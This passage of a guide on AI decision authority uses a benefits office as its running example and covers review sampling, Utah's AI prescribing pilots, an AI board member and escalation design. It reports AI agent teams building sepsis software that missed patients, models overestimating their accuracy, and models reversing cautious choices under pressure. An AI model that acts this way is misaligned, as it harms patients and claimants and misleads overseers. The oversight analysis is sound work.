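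Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone has thought of. They also don't measure how many cases wrongly fail to reach a reviewer, such as claims that the fraud model should have flagged and didn't. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for the main US food assistance programme. Even if the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviews guided by AI alone would bring only 21 jurisdictions within the target for payment errors. Combining these with ordinary reviews, which can find errors in cases the AI did not flag, would bring 27 within the target. An office should therefore give its reviewers some randomly chosen unflagged cases.

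### Relaxing review as evidence accumulates

If reviewers find almost nothing wrong for months, an organisation will reasonably want to use their time elsewhere. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began offering acne treatment chosen by AI after the state set aside its rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The pilot covers eight creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne.

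| Patients | What physicians do, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Review each prescription before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Review each prescription afterwards, once a week |
| All later patients | Check at least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 patients instead of 400. A registry entry based on the pilot should therefore cite the agreement itself.

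If the first 100 patients had no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same rule of thumb. That record would also be weak evidence about rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, the chance of seeing none would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the company told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Samples of 100 or 500 would be far too small for decisions to suspend people's income.

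The last stage detects problems slowly. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and by then some patients will have used the cream for weeks. Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review*, and for serious problems these reports matter more than the sample. The company also has to report how often the AI and the physicians agree. That figure would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, because automation bias makes them more likely to agree with it.

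An earlier Utah pilot shows why someone outside the project should help set the stages. It lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal at that stage. The state later dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla, by contrast, met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board oversees Nolla's reviews.

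The ICO would not count Utah's later stages as human involvement, because it rejects both spot checks and reviews after the decision. The two approaches are partly compatible, because sampling measures how well an organisation's system works, while reviewing a case can protect the person in it.

Switching from having a person decide every case to having a person check a sample can change the legal basis of the decisions. A British benefits office that began checking only a sample of suspensions would owe claimants the safeguards for automated decisions from that day, and one in the EU would first need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. Where a law requires a person to make each decision, as the Platform Work Directive does for suspending a worker's account, an organisation cannot switch to sampling, however good its evidence.

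Where the law allows human review to be relaxed, the entry should set the terms before the first case. It should state the number of patients or claims to be reviewed, the highest error rate that would allow the next stage, who confirms that the system has met it, and what result would bring back full review. The person who confirms this should not be the manager whose budget benefits. Dixon's adaptive scheme adds a useful restriction by making authority depend on outside validation rather than the AI's reported confidence. The count should restart when the supplier replaces the model, because the evidence was about the old one.

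## What the AI system may do: recommend, block or vote

An organisation that relaxes human review gives its AI system more power, so the registry entry has to state what that power is. The "AI role" field should list the actions the system may take, because a label such as "assistant" or "critic" doesn't specify them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) assign authority separately for each action, such as proposing, approving, stopping or escalating. They point out that an AI critic may find a problem in a research project and still have no authority to stop the work. Their framework is conceptual and untested, but it suits this field.

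### Six powers

The decision owner is accountable for the result whether the system may recommend, block or vote. The last column of this table shows who is accountable for the system's part in that result.

| Power | Example in the benefits office | What the registry must record | Who answers for the system's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply information | Lists a claimant's bank deposits | Which records it searches | Whoever maintains the records |
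| Recommend | Displays "suspend payment" | Its error rate, and what the reviewer must check | Whoever approved the model for this use |
| Select the options people see | Shows the caseworker two possible actions | The rule for leaving options out, and how to see the rest | Whoever set the rule |
| Block pending human review | Holds a suspension that looks mistaken | The grounds, who can release the hold and how soon | Whoever must review the hold |
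| Vote | Casts one of five votes on the fraud threshold | The law that allows it, and whether the system counts towards the quorum | Whoever gave it the vote |
| Decide within limits | Renews payments below a fixed amount | The limits, and who can change them or stop the system | Whoever set the limits |

A power lower in the table doesn't always give the system more influence. A system with one of five votes changes the result only when the other four are split evenly, while a system that selects the options affects every case.

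Limits work only if the system can't change them. Zheng and colleagues treat changing an authorisation rule as an action that itself requires authority. If software may renew payments of up to $500, the entry should name the person who can raise the limit to $600.

### Authority without a vote

An AI system with no vote can still have authority over a decision if it chooses which options people see and how they are worded. Suppose it shows a caseworker two options, "suspend payment" and "refer to fraud team". She is free to choose either, but telephoning the claimant isn't listed. The wording can also affect her choice, because the same suspension could be described as "protect $900 of public money" or "stop a family's income for a month".

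The office may not have chosen these preferences itself. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied alignment, the training a vendor uses to steer a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The paper's title refers to the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce after that training. A customer can change the prompts and the workflow, but not the training.

Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or keep producing and monitor the contamination. Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option chose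 it less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Reversals |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The totals differ because Park left out dilemmas in which a model didn't favour the cautious option to begin with.

A model's neutral answers give some warning of how hard it will be to move. If it chooses the cautious option with probability *p*, the smallest shift that could produce a reversal is

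−½ · ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)),

measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%, so a model that almost always gives the same answer needs a much larger push.

Park also asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Before alignment, the model ranked shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After alignment, it ranked shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Alignment changed which group the model most often ranked first, but the model's overall distance from treating the groups equally hardly changed, falling from 0.316 to 0.300.

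Rigidity can be useful. A food company, for example, may want software that keeps recommending a halt whatever the shareholders would prefer. Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but three short framings are weak evidence for that, since a customer could also supply new facts. The experiment used small models and no human participants, so it can't show how much the models' preferences would have changed anyone's decision.

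### Recovering the missing options

Research suggests that reviewers rely less on an AI's view if they record their own first, but this helps little if the software has already chosen what they read. A caseworker who forms her view from the six deposits the software picked out still depends on its selection. She should start from the claim file and write down the possible actions before opening the software's list. The evidence covers recommendations, not lists of options, so an office should try this on past cases first.

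A second vendor's model might suggest something the first one left out. Under the same pressure, GPT reversed 15 times and Claude once, so models from different vendors do differ. But neither reversed in the dilemmas about physical safety or honesty, so swapping one for the other there would have changed little. A colleague who hasn't seen either model's answer may be more useful.

An office can also test the model before buying it. It could take a past claim and add a fact that should change the answer, such as proof that a large deposit was a repaid loan, then run the claim 50 times. If the model still recommends suspension in 48 runs, caseworkers shouldn't see its recommendations on claims of that kind. Park advises repeating the test whenever the vendor updates the model, and not letting AI rank the options where its range of answers is narrow.

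### One-way vetoes

A one-way veto lets an AI system stop an action but not release it. In the benefits office, a second model could check the suspensions that caseworkers have approved and hold any that look wrong, such as one based on a bank record that seems to belong to someone else. Payments would continue until a person confirmed or cancelled the suspension. If the model held a suspension by mistake, the county would pay a few days' extra benefit. A model that could also release suspensions might stop someone's income by mistake.

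The drawback of letting the model block decisions is false alarms. Suppose caseworkers approve 1,000 suspensions a month, and the model holds 80% of the wrongful ones and 10% of the correct ones. Each hold takes a person 12 minutes to review.

| | If 5% of suspensions are wrongful | If 1% are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions held | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct suspensions held | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
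| Share of holds that are justified | 30% | 7% |
| Review time per wrongful suspension caught | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

As caseworkers make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the model's holds are false alarms. A reviewer who finds that 13 out of 14 holds are groundless will be tempted to release the next one unread. The owner should narrow the grounds for a hold before that happens, even if the model then misses a few more mistakes. The registry entry also needs a deadline for reviewing holds, because a hold that is never reviewed has the same effect as a refusal.

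A veto protects people only if they can safely wait. Software that held payments instead of suspensions would do what the Dutch authority fined Uber for. In California, an insurer could break the law if its algorithm held an approved scan as medically unnecessary, even if a physician released the scan the next day.

### SKAI and Diella

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has an AI system called SKAI on its board. The government, the fund's only shareholder, appointed SKAI on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes it as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights.

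Kazakh law doesn't appear to allow an AI system to be a director, because Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies limits the role to natural persons. The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, replied that under its own special law, the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the shareholder. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, answers that this provision only settles who elects the directors and doesn't address who is eligible.

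The financial regulator took the same view as Ospanov. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the regulator's reply to an association of minority shareholders in January 2026. The regulator said the rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility.

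The fund still kept SKAI on the board. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice from May 2026, reported that the board had eight members, which matches the seven people on the fund's list plus SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all of them people, although the fund had told the exchange that SKAI was an independent director.

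SKAI's independence is doubtful in any case. It runs on a supercomputer that belongs to one of the fund's companies, a government ministry owns the underlying language model, and the prime minister chairs the board.

In its first months, SKAI took part in six meetings, each with three to seven items, and, like the other members, voted for almost every item, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). That is 18 to 42 votes, too few and too uniform to show whether SKAI adds anything. A fair test would use proposals whose outcomes SKAI hasn't seen, which may rule out past proposals that turned out badly, because SKAI already has the board's decisions since 2008.

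SKAI's vote could block a proposal in a close vote. If all seven people vote and a proposal needs more votes for than against, SKAI could turn a 4–3 approval into a tie, which would defeat the proposal unless the chair could break the tie. SKAI couldn't turn a 3–4 defeat into an approval. Its seat could also affect the quorum. If half the members must attend, a board of eight needs four, so three people and SKAI would be enough. If SKAI's seat is invalid, the board has seven members and needs four people.

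Ospanov also asks who signs when the board votes by written ballot. Kazakh directors may not delegate their duties, but someone has to load SKAI's documents and submit its ballot. Certain shareholders and directors can challenge a board decision that breaks the law, so Ospanov advises investors to seek written promises of compensation if a court annuls a decision SKAI took part in. IHC, an Abu Dhabi company, avoided the problem by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer that can comment on the discussion but not vote.

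In November 2026 a court ordered the detention of the chief executive of Kazakhstan's state fund Samruk-Kazyna, who was also a board member, on suspicion of corruption, according to Interfax's *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"*. The prime minister promised to strengthen boards and make managers more personally responsible. An AI board member can't bear personal responsibility, so a registry should give the vote to a person who has read the AI's opinion.

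Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* sets a goal of making 70% of the fund's management decisions "with the involvement of artificial intelligence" within two years. Involvement could mean anything from AI looking up a figure to AI making the decision alone.

Albania's AI system Diella has a grander title but less clear powers. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister responsible for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. Legal responsibility therefore stayed with a person, and a registry entry for Albanian procurement would still have to name the official who can lawfully award each contract. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. They would record sittings and suggest responses, which are powers to inform and recommend.

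### Teams of AI agents

Many AI systems now consist of several agents that divide the work. This division can recreate the benefits office's original problem, in which everyone did their own part and nobody was responsible for the suspension. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

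In the main task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost of care to $1,000 a patient or less. No software could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between overspending and missing patients who would die.

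The teams' software usually missed more patients than the single agents' software. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, its share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 1 to 5 points with the two weakest. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

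The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to have any agent test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but explained the gap in the news task less well.

| Change to the sepsis team | Estimated gain in cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
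| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5, not statistically significant |
| A safety document written by the managing agent | 15.2 |
| A safety lead | 26.4 |
| The document and the lead together | 31.8 |
| For comparison, one agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The safety lead, one of the eight coding agents, was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file to fix a problem. Other arrangements didn't reliably help. Some teams let reviewer agents block a colleague's work until they approved it, while others told every agent to take responsibility for safety or to report concerns to the managing agent. For a registry, this suggests that letting agents block individual pieces of work doesn't replace giving one agent authority over the whole system.

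All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family. In the task, catching more patients always cost more money, so a higher safety score wasn't better in every respect. Srinivasan and colleagues show that naming a lead agent can change how a team behaves, but the lead was software and can't answer the claimant's lawyer. An entry for a team of agents should therefore name the lead agent, list what it may change, and name the person who owns the decision.

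### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In all these arrangements, people at least set the limits. In late November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give up that control. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge.

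Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

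Microsoft's September draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task that it can finish only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft is evidence of the company's intentions but not of how its models behave.

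The case for letting AI decide rests on accuracy and speed. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that adding a person made results worse where the AI alone did better than the person alone. If a model wrongly suspended fewer claimants than caseworkers did, requiring a caseworker to decide would harm the people the requirement was meant to protect. Some decisions, such as how to defend a ship against incoming missiles, also leave no time for a person to act.

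Opponents reply that someone must answer for the result, since a claimant can question an official and the county can dismiss one, but they can't question or dismiss software. That is a good reason to name an owner, but it doesn't mean a person must approve every case. The owner can answer for the system's limits and for keeping the system within them.

Consent is harder to deal with. A model can be more accurate only if people agree on what counts as a mistake, and Park's rankings show that models differ in whose interests they rank first. An error rate can't determine how much hardship to honest claimants is acceptable to catch one more fraud. The people affected by that choice have a claim to be heard on it, or at least to vote out whoever made it.

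Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful in deciding what an AI system may do, though one system can do both. Checking a claim against a fraud threshold is a task, while setting that threshold for 200,000 claims is closer to governing. A county could reasonably let software check claims but have officials who answer to voters set the threshold.

Organisations may find that limit hard to keep. Park suggests that they will tend to give AI the decisions their own people can't agree on, because a model with fixed preferences spares them the argument, and that they may then lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves. Park presents this as an open problem. An organisation worried about it could set an expiry date on the AI's authority and have its staff keep deciding some of the cases, so that they can still take the decision back.

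## Designing escalation paths

A limit on what software may decide works only if someone receives the cases that fall outside it. The escalation path for those cases consists of a trigger, a recipient, the information sent, a deadline, a deputy, a default outcome and a closing record.

### Triggers

Escalation triggers should be events that software or a clerk can recognise, because an instruction to "escalate difficult cases" leaves a tired caseworker to judge what counts as difficult.

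| Trigger | Example in the benefits office | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer and the AI disagree | The caseworker wants to suspend a claim that the model cleared | A senior caseworker |
| A veto | The lawyer refuses a suspension | The head of claims, who withdraws it or sends the dispute on |
| Low confidence | The estimated chance of error is above the entry's threshold | An investigator |
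| An unfamiliar case | The claimant's income comes in a form that past claims didn't include | An investigator |
| High stakes | The suspension would stop a household's only income | The head of claims, however confident the model is |
| A complaint | The claimant says the bank record isn't hers | Someone who took no part in the decision |
| A missing participant | The reviewer is on leave | The named deputy |

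Escalating every disagreement with the model would discourage caseworkers from refusing its recommendations, just as requiring written reasons only for refusals does. A caseworker's decision not to suspend should take effect, and only a proposal to suspend against the model's advice should be escalated.

Unfamiliar cases need their own trigger because a model can be confident about them and wrong. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River was too warm for salmon. Their model was wrong on 7.3% of days at the site where they trained it, but on between 34% and 83% of days at ten other river stations. A separate check measured how far each day's readings lay from the training data and flagged every day at all ten stations. Every case there therefore went to a person, which is safe but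 makes the model useless until someone recalibrates it locally. Such a check would also miss a change in the rules. If the county raised its savings limit, the bank balances would look familiar but the right answers would be different.

A fixed limit triggers escalation regardless of how confident the AI system is. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an AI insurance agent that may quote for properties worth up to £10 million. When it proposes a quote for a £15 million property, separate software rejects the proposal and sends it to a senior underwriter, even if the agent reports 99% confidence.

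### When a review is worth its cost

For triggers based on confidence, the entry needs a number. Sending a case to a person is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *c* > *R*,

where *p* is the probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong, *H* is the harm a wrong one would do, *c* is the probability that the person catches the mistake, and *R* is the cost of the review. Suppose a wrongful suspension does $20,000 of harm, an investigator catches 60% of mistakes, and her two hours on the case cost $120. The threshold is then 120 / (20,000 × 0.6), or 1%. Where the law requires a reviewer for every suspension, the rule can't excuse the office from that review, but it can help decide which claims also go to the investigator.

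| Assumptions | Escalate when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| Harm $20,000, catch rate 60%, review $120 | 1% |
| The same, with a reviewer who catches everything | 0.6% |
| The same as the first row, with a reviewer who catches 10% | 6% |
| The same as the first row, but the error is a missed fraud costing $900 | 22% |

The same model therefore needs different escalation thresholds for different recommendations. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of a safe day should go to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of a warm day when that chance is above 33%.

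Mathematically, the rule also implies that an office should send fewer cases to a poor reviewer. But if an investigator catches only one mistake in ten, the office should first find out why.

Reviewers can introduce mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this with *r*, the probability that a case is wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *r* + *R*/*H*. If the investigator leaves 3% of cases wrong, the threshold rises to 3.6%. This version suits a reviewer who decides each case afresh, while the catch rate suits one who only corrects the errors she finds.

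In the river study, review improved accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than about 93% of the time, the model's own accuracy on the days sent for review. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%.

### Calibrated confidence

The cost rule works only if *p* is calibrated. For example, about 1% of the recommendations that a system gives a 1% chance of error should be wrong. Suppose the fraud model reports a 0.5% chance of error on claims where the true figure is 5%. The office won't escalate those claims, even though a $120 review of each would prevent an average of $600 of harm.

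Checking calibration near a 1% threshold takes a lot of data. Yu and colleagues had 1,195 past cases and concluded that they needed a longer record. The office also has to check whole decisions, because a system's confidence in each item can be well calibrated and still understate the risk of an error somewhere in the file. If a claim rests on 50 bank entries, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being misread, the chance of at least one misreading is 4.9%.

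Language models are unreliable at deciding when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, then asked them whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. GPT-5 mini escalated half its cases when its predictions were about 53% accurate, while GPT-5 nano still escalated half when its predictions were 91% accurate. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5 mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. On one set of loan cases, it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points.

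DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved a small model's choices by training it to work out the expected cost first. When the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, the trained model made the right choice in all but one test case. Without that figure, the model generated its own and was right about 84% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an office should still estimate *p* from its own audited cases, not from the confidence a model reports.

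### Learning to defer

Researchers have also trained systems to choose which cases to pass to an expert, an approach called learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the field's standard method, which adds "pass to the expert" to the model's possible answers and rewards that choice in training when the expert was right. With enough data, the system should learn to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. This rule considers only accuracy, so designers have to account separately for review costs and for some errors doing more harm than others.

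Later work no longer assumes that an expert's accuracy stays constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy scans fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system estimates the expert's current reliability. When they simulated an image labeller whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through a session, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for standard deferral. Replaying the labeller's real answers gave a similar gain, though from only 200 answers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, against a usual workload of 50.

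These systems need an hourly record of each reviewer's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use this record to monitor staff, so the registry entry should allow it to be used only to route cases.

People often have information that the system lacks, which is a harder problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proved that the part of the system that assigns cases must be able to identify where the person is better than the model. It can't do this fully when the person relies on information it doesn't have. In the benefits office, the file may not show which claims a telephone call would clear up. Caseworkers and claimants therefore need their own ways to trigger a review.

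More elaborate methods don't always beat a simple threshold. In the river study, escalating on the model's plain confidence led to a loss of 0.42 review units a day, compared with 1.05 and 1.31 for two adapted versions of learned deferral. The researchers trained those versions on only 707 cases with simulated experts, so the result doesn't show that learned deferral is worse in general. But it is a reason for an office to start with calibrated confidence and fixed limits, and to adopt a learned system only if that does better on the office's own past cases.

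### Recipients, information and deadlines

The recipient of an escalation should have something the sender lacks, such as more authority, time or knowledge. A dispute about a bank record should go to an investigator, a dispute about the statute to a senior lawyer, and a dispute about how much hardship is acceptable to the head of claims. Sending all three to the caseworker's line manager would add a delay and might not help resolve them.

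In O'Reilly's design, the recipient sees the evidence the agent used, its proposed action and the reason for escalation. The recipient can override the block, or change or abandon the proposal. An entry for the benefits office should also include the deadline, what happens when it passes and what the caseworker has already checked. Without a record of those checks, the investigator may spend her two hours repeating the caseworker's telephone call.

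The deadlines in an escalation path have to add up to less than the time available. If the model flags a claim on Monday and the county pays benefits on Friday, the reviewer might have until Tuesday noon, the investigator until Wednesday noon and the head of claims until Thursday noon. If each of them had two working days instead, a claim that went through all three could take six working days and miss the payment run.

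Each recipient of escalated cases needs a deputy with the same power to decide. The case should pass to the deputy automatically when the deadline expires, because an absent person can't be relied on to forward it. In a public body, the deputy's power must also be lawfully delegated. An office can test this by sending a dummy case through the escalation path during a holiday week.

### How software waits for an answer

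Software can easily pause an action only before it sends the command. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes software that saves the state of the task, registers a request with a named authority, notifies that person and resumes only when an answer arrives. Once the command has gone out, stopping the action means repairing its effects. A county can send a missed payment later, but it can't unsend an email telling a landlord that a tenant's benefit has stopped. Tallam therefore proposes requiring explicit permission in advance for irreversible actions.

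The facts may change while a case awaits review. A caseworker might approve a suspension on Wednesday using Monday's file, even though the claimant sent the missing bank statement on Tuesday. O'Reilly's design shows the reviewer the file as it stood when the agent made its proposal, then compares that file with current records before acting on the approval. If too much has changed, the software rejects the approval.

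Tallam's design also blocks an action unless every relevant control confirms that it is allowed, so the action cannot proceed if an approval server has crashed. Tallam has tested the core of the software but not the whole design with a working agent.

### Stopping or proceeding at the deadline

When nobody answers, refusing to act isn't always the safer choice. Let *H* be the harm of acting on a wrong recommendation and *W* the harm of failing to act on a right one. Proceeding is better only if

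*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *W*.

If a wrongful suspension does $20,000 of harm and another month of payments to a fraudster costs $900, the software should suspend a claim only when the chance of error is below 4.3%. In the EU it generally couldn't do so even then, because it would be acting alone. For a system that recommends sending ambulances, if failing to send a needed ambulance is 50 times as bad as sending an unnecessary one, the ambulance should go unless the recommendation is at least 98% likely to be wrong.

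There is often a useful option between stopping and continuing unchanged. At the deadline, the benefits office could keep paying while it writes to the claimant for documents. Tallam's design allows for this by letting an agent continue with fewer permissions.

The default outcome should not close the case. If payments continue because nobody reviewed a flag, the claim should go to the next person in the escalation path, with a new deadline. Otherwise, a real fraud could continue for years.

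The closing record should state the trigger, who made the decision, the evidence they used and how long each step took. The person who raised the case should also hear the result. These records help to estimate *p* and *c*, but they cover only escalated cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points to the same problem in systems that learn only from people's answers to deferred cases. The office's random sample for estimating the AI's error rate can also show cases that the triggers miss.

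### When two veto holders disagree

Suppose the lawyer refuses to let the fraud model go live without a human check on every suspension, and the budget manager refuses to pay for the checks. Neither has to give way, so the decision never gets made. The registry entry should name someone above both of them to decide if they can't agree by a set deadline. It should also limit what that person can overrule. The chief executive can find more money or drop the project, but overruling the lawyer wouldn't make an unlawful system lawful. If the chief executive doubts the legal advice, the next step is a second legal opinion or a court. Some laws provide a tie-breaker, such as Germany's conciliation boards.

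Approvals can also deadlock without any disagreement, when approvers are waiting for each other. For example, the privacy officer won't sign until the security team has tested the system, and the security team won't test it until the privacy officer has signed. Programmers call this circular waiting. An organisation can find it in advance by drawing an arrow from each approver to whoever that approver must wait for, and looking for loops. One approver can break a loop by signing on condition that the other's check succeeds.

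### Emergency powers

Some decisions can't wait for the full escalation path. The EU's AI Act offers a clear model for these in its rules on police use of live facial recognition in public places. The police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case they can start without it, but must ask within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

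A registry can copy that structure. In the benefits office, a duty manager might be able to release a held payment alone on a Friday evening if a family has no money for food. The entry would cap the amount, end the power on Monday morning and require a panel to review each use that day. It should also state what happens if the panel disagrees with a release. The county might stop further payments without punishing a manager who followed the rules, since managers would otherwise avoid using the power when a family needed it.

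Frequent emergencies usually mean that the ordinary path is too slow. If the duty manager releases payments every Friday, the office should shorten its deadlines.

### Routes outside the organisation

The person affected must be able to take the case outside the organization. In the EU she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and many countries have an ombudsman or a benefits tribunal. The registry entry should list each external route with its time limit, because a six-week internal review is harmful if the right to appeal expires after four weeks.

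It matters whether payments continue during the appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before ending a person's welfare payments, since someone with no other income may be unable to live while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it decided that disability benefits could stop before a hearing, reasoning that they don't depend on financial need and that medical evidence is easier to judge on paper. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the probable value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. These are close to the four quantities in the cost rule, though the judges didn't reduce them to a formula.

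When a tribunal upholds an appeal because the model made a mistake, such as matching a claimant with another person's bank account, the office should also look for the same mistake in claims where nobody appealed.

### Ignored alerts, full queues and punished staff

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the software warned about trivial risks as well as serious ones. But people who dismiss dozens of pointless warnings start to dismiss important ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

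Ranking alerts by severity seems to help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. At the hospital that ranked its alerts, doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe ones, compared with 10% at the hospital that displayed all alerts alike. Doctors at the first hospital also accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the second, but their software didn't let them override these. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the ranking may not explain the whole gap.

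Even people who read every alert can fall behind. If an investigator can finish four escalated claims a day and *a* claims arrive each day, the average claim takes 1/(4 − *a*) days, including waiting, under the simplest queueing model with random arrivals.

| Claims arriving each day | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 day |
| 3.5 | 2 days |
| 3.9 | 10 days |
| 4 or more | Keeps growing |

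A small change in the threshold can therefore delay reviews so much that they become useless. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this by including the delay each review causes for other cases in that review's cost. If that delay did $80 of harm, the investigator's review would cost $200 instead of $120, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 1.7%.

Wang and Rachev (2026) show in *Operating Imperfect AI* that, in theory, the threshold should rise as the backlog grows and fall as the model becomes less reliable. These conditions can occur together, since a failing model produces more cases to check. They also show that beyond a certain point, no threshold can keep the system safe without an endless queue, so the office has to add staff or stop using the model. Raising the threshold as the backlog grows also makes a claimant's chance of review depend on how busy the office is that week, which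 is hard to defend to the claimant and unlawful where the law requires a reviewer for every case.

O'Reilly's design limits each agent to a set number of escalations, such as three an hour, and suspends an agent that exceeds it. This protects reviewers from a malfunctioning agent. But more than three difficult claims could arrive in an hour by chance, so the office would need a way to process the remaining claims by hand while the agent is suspended.

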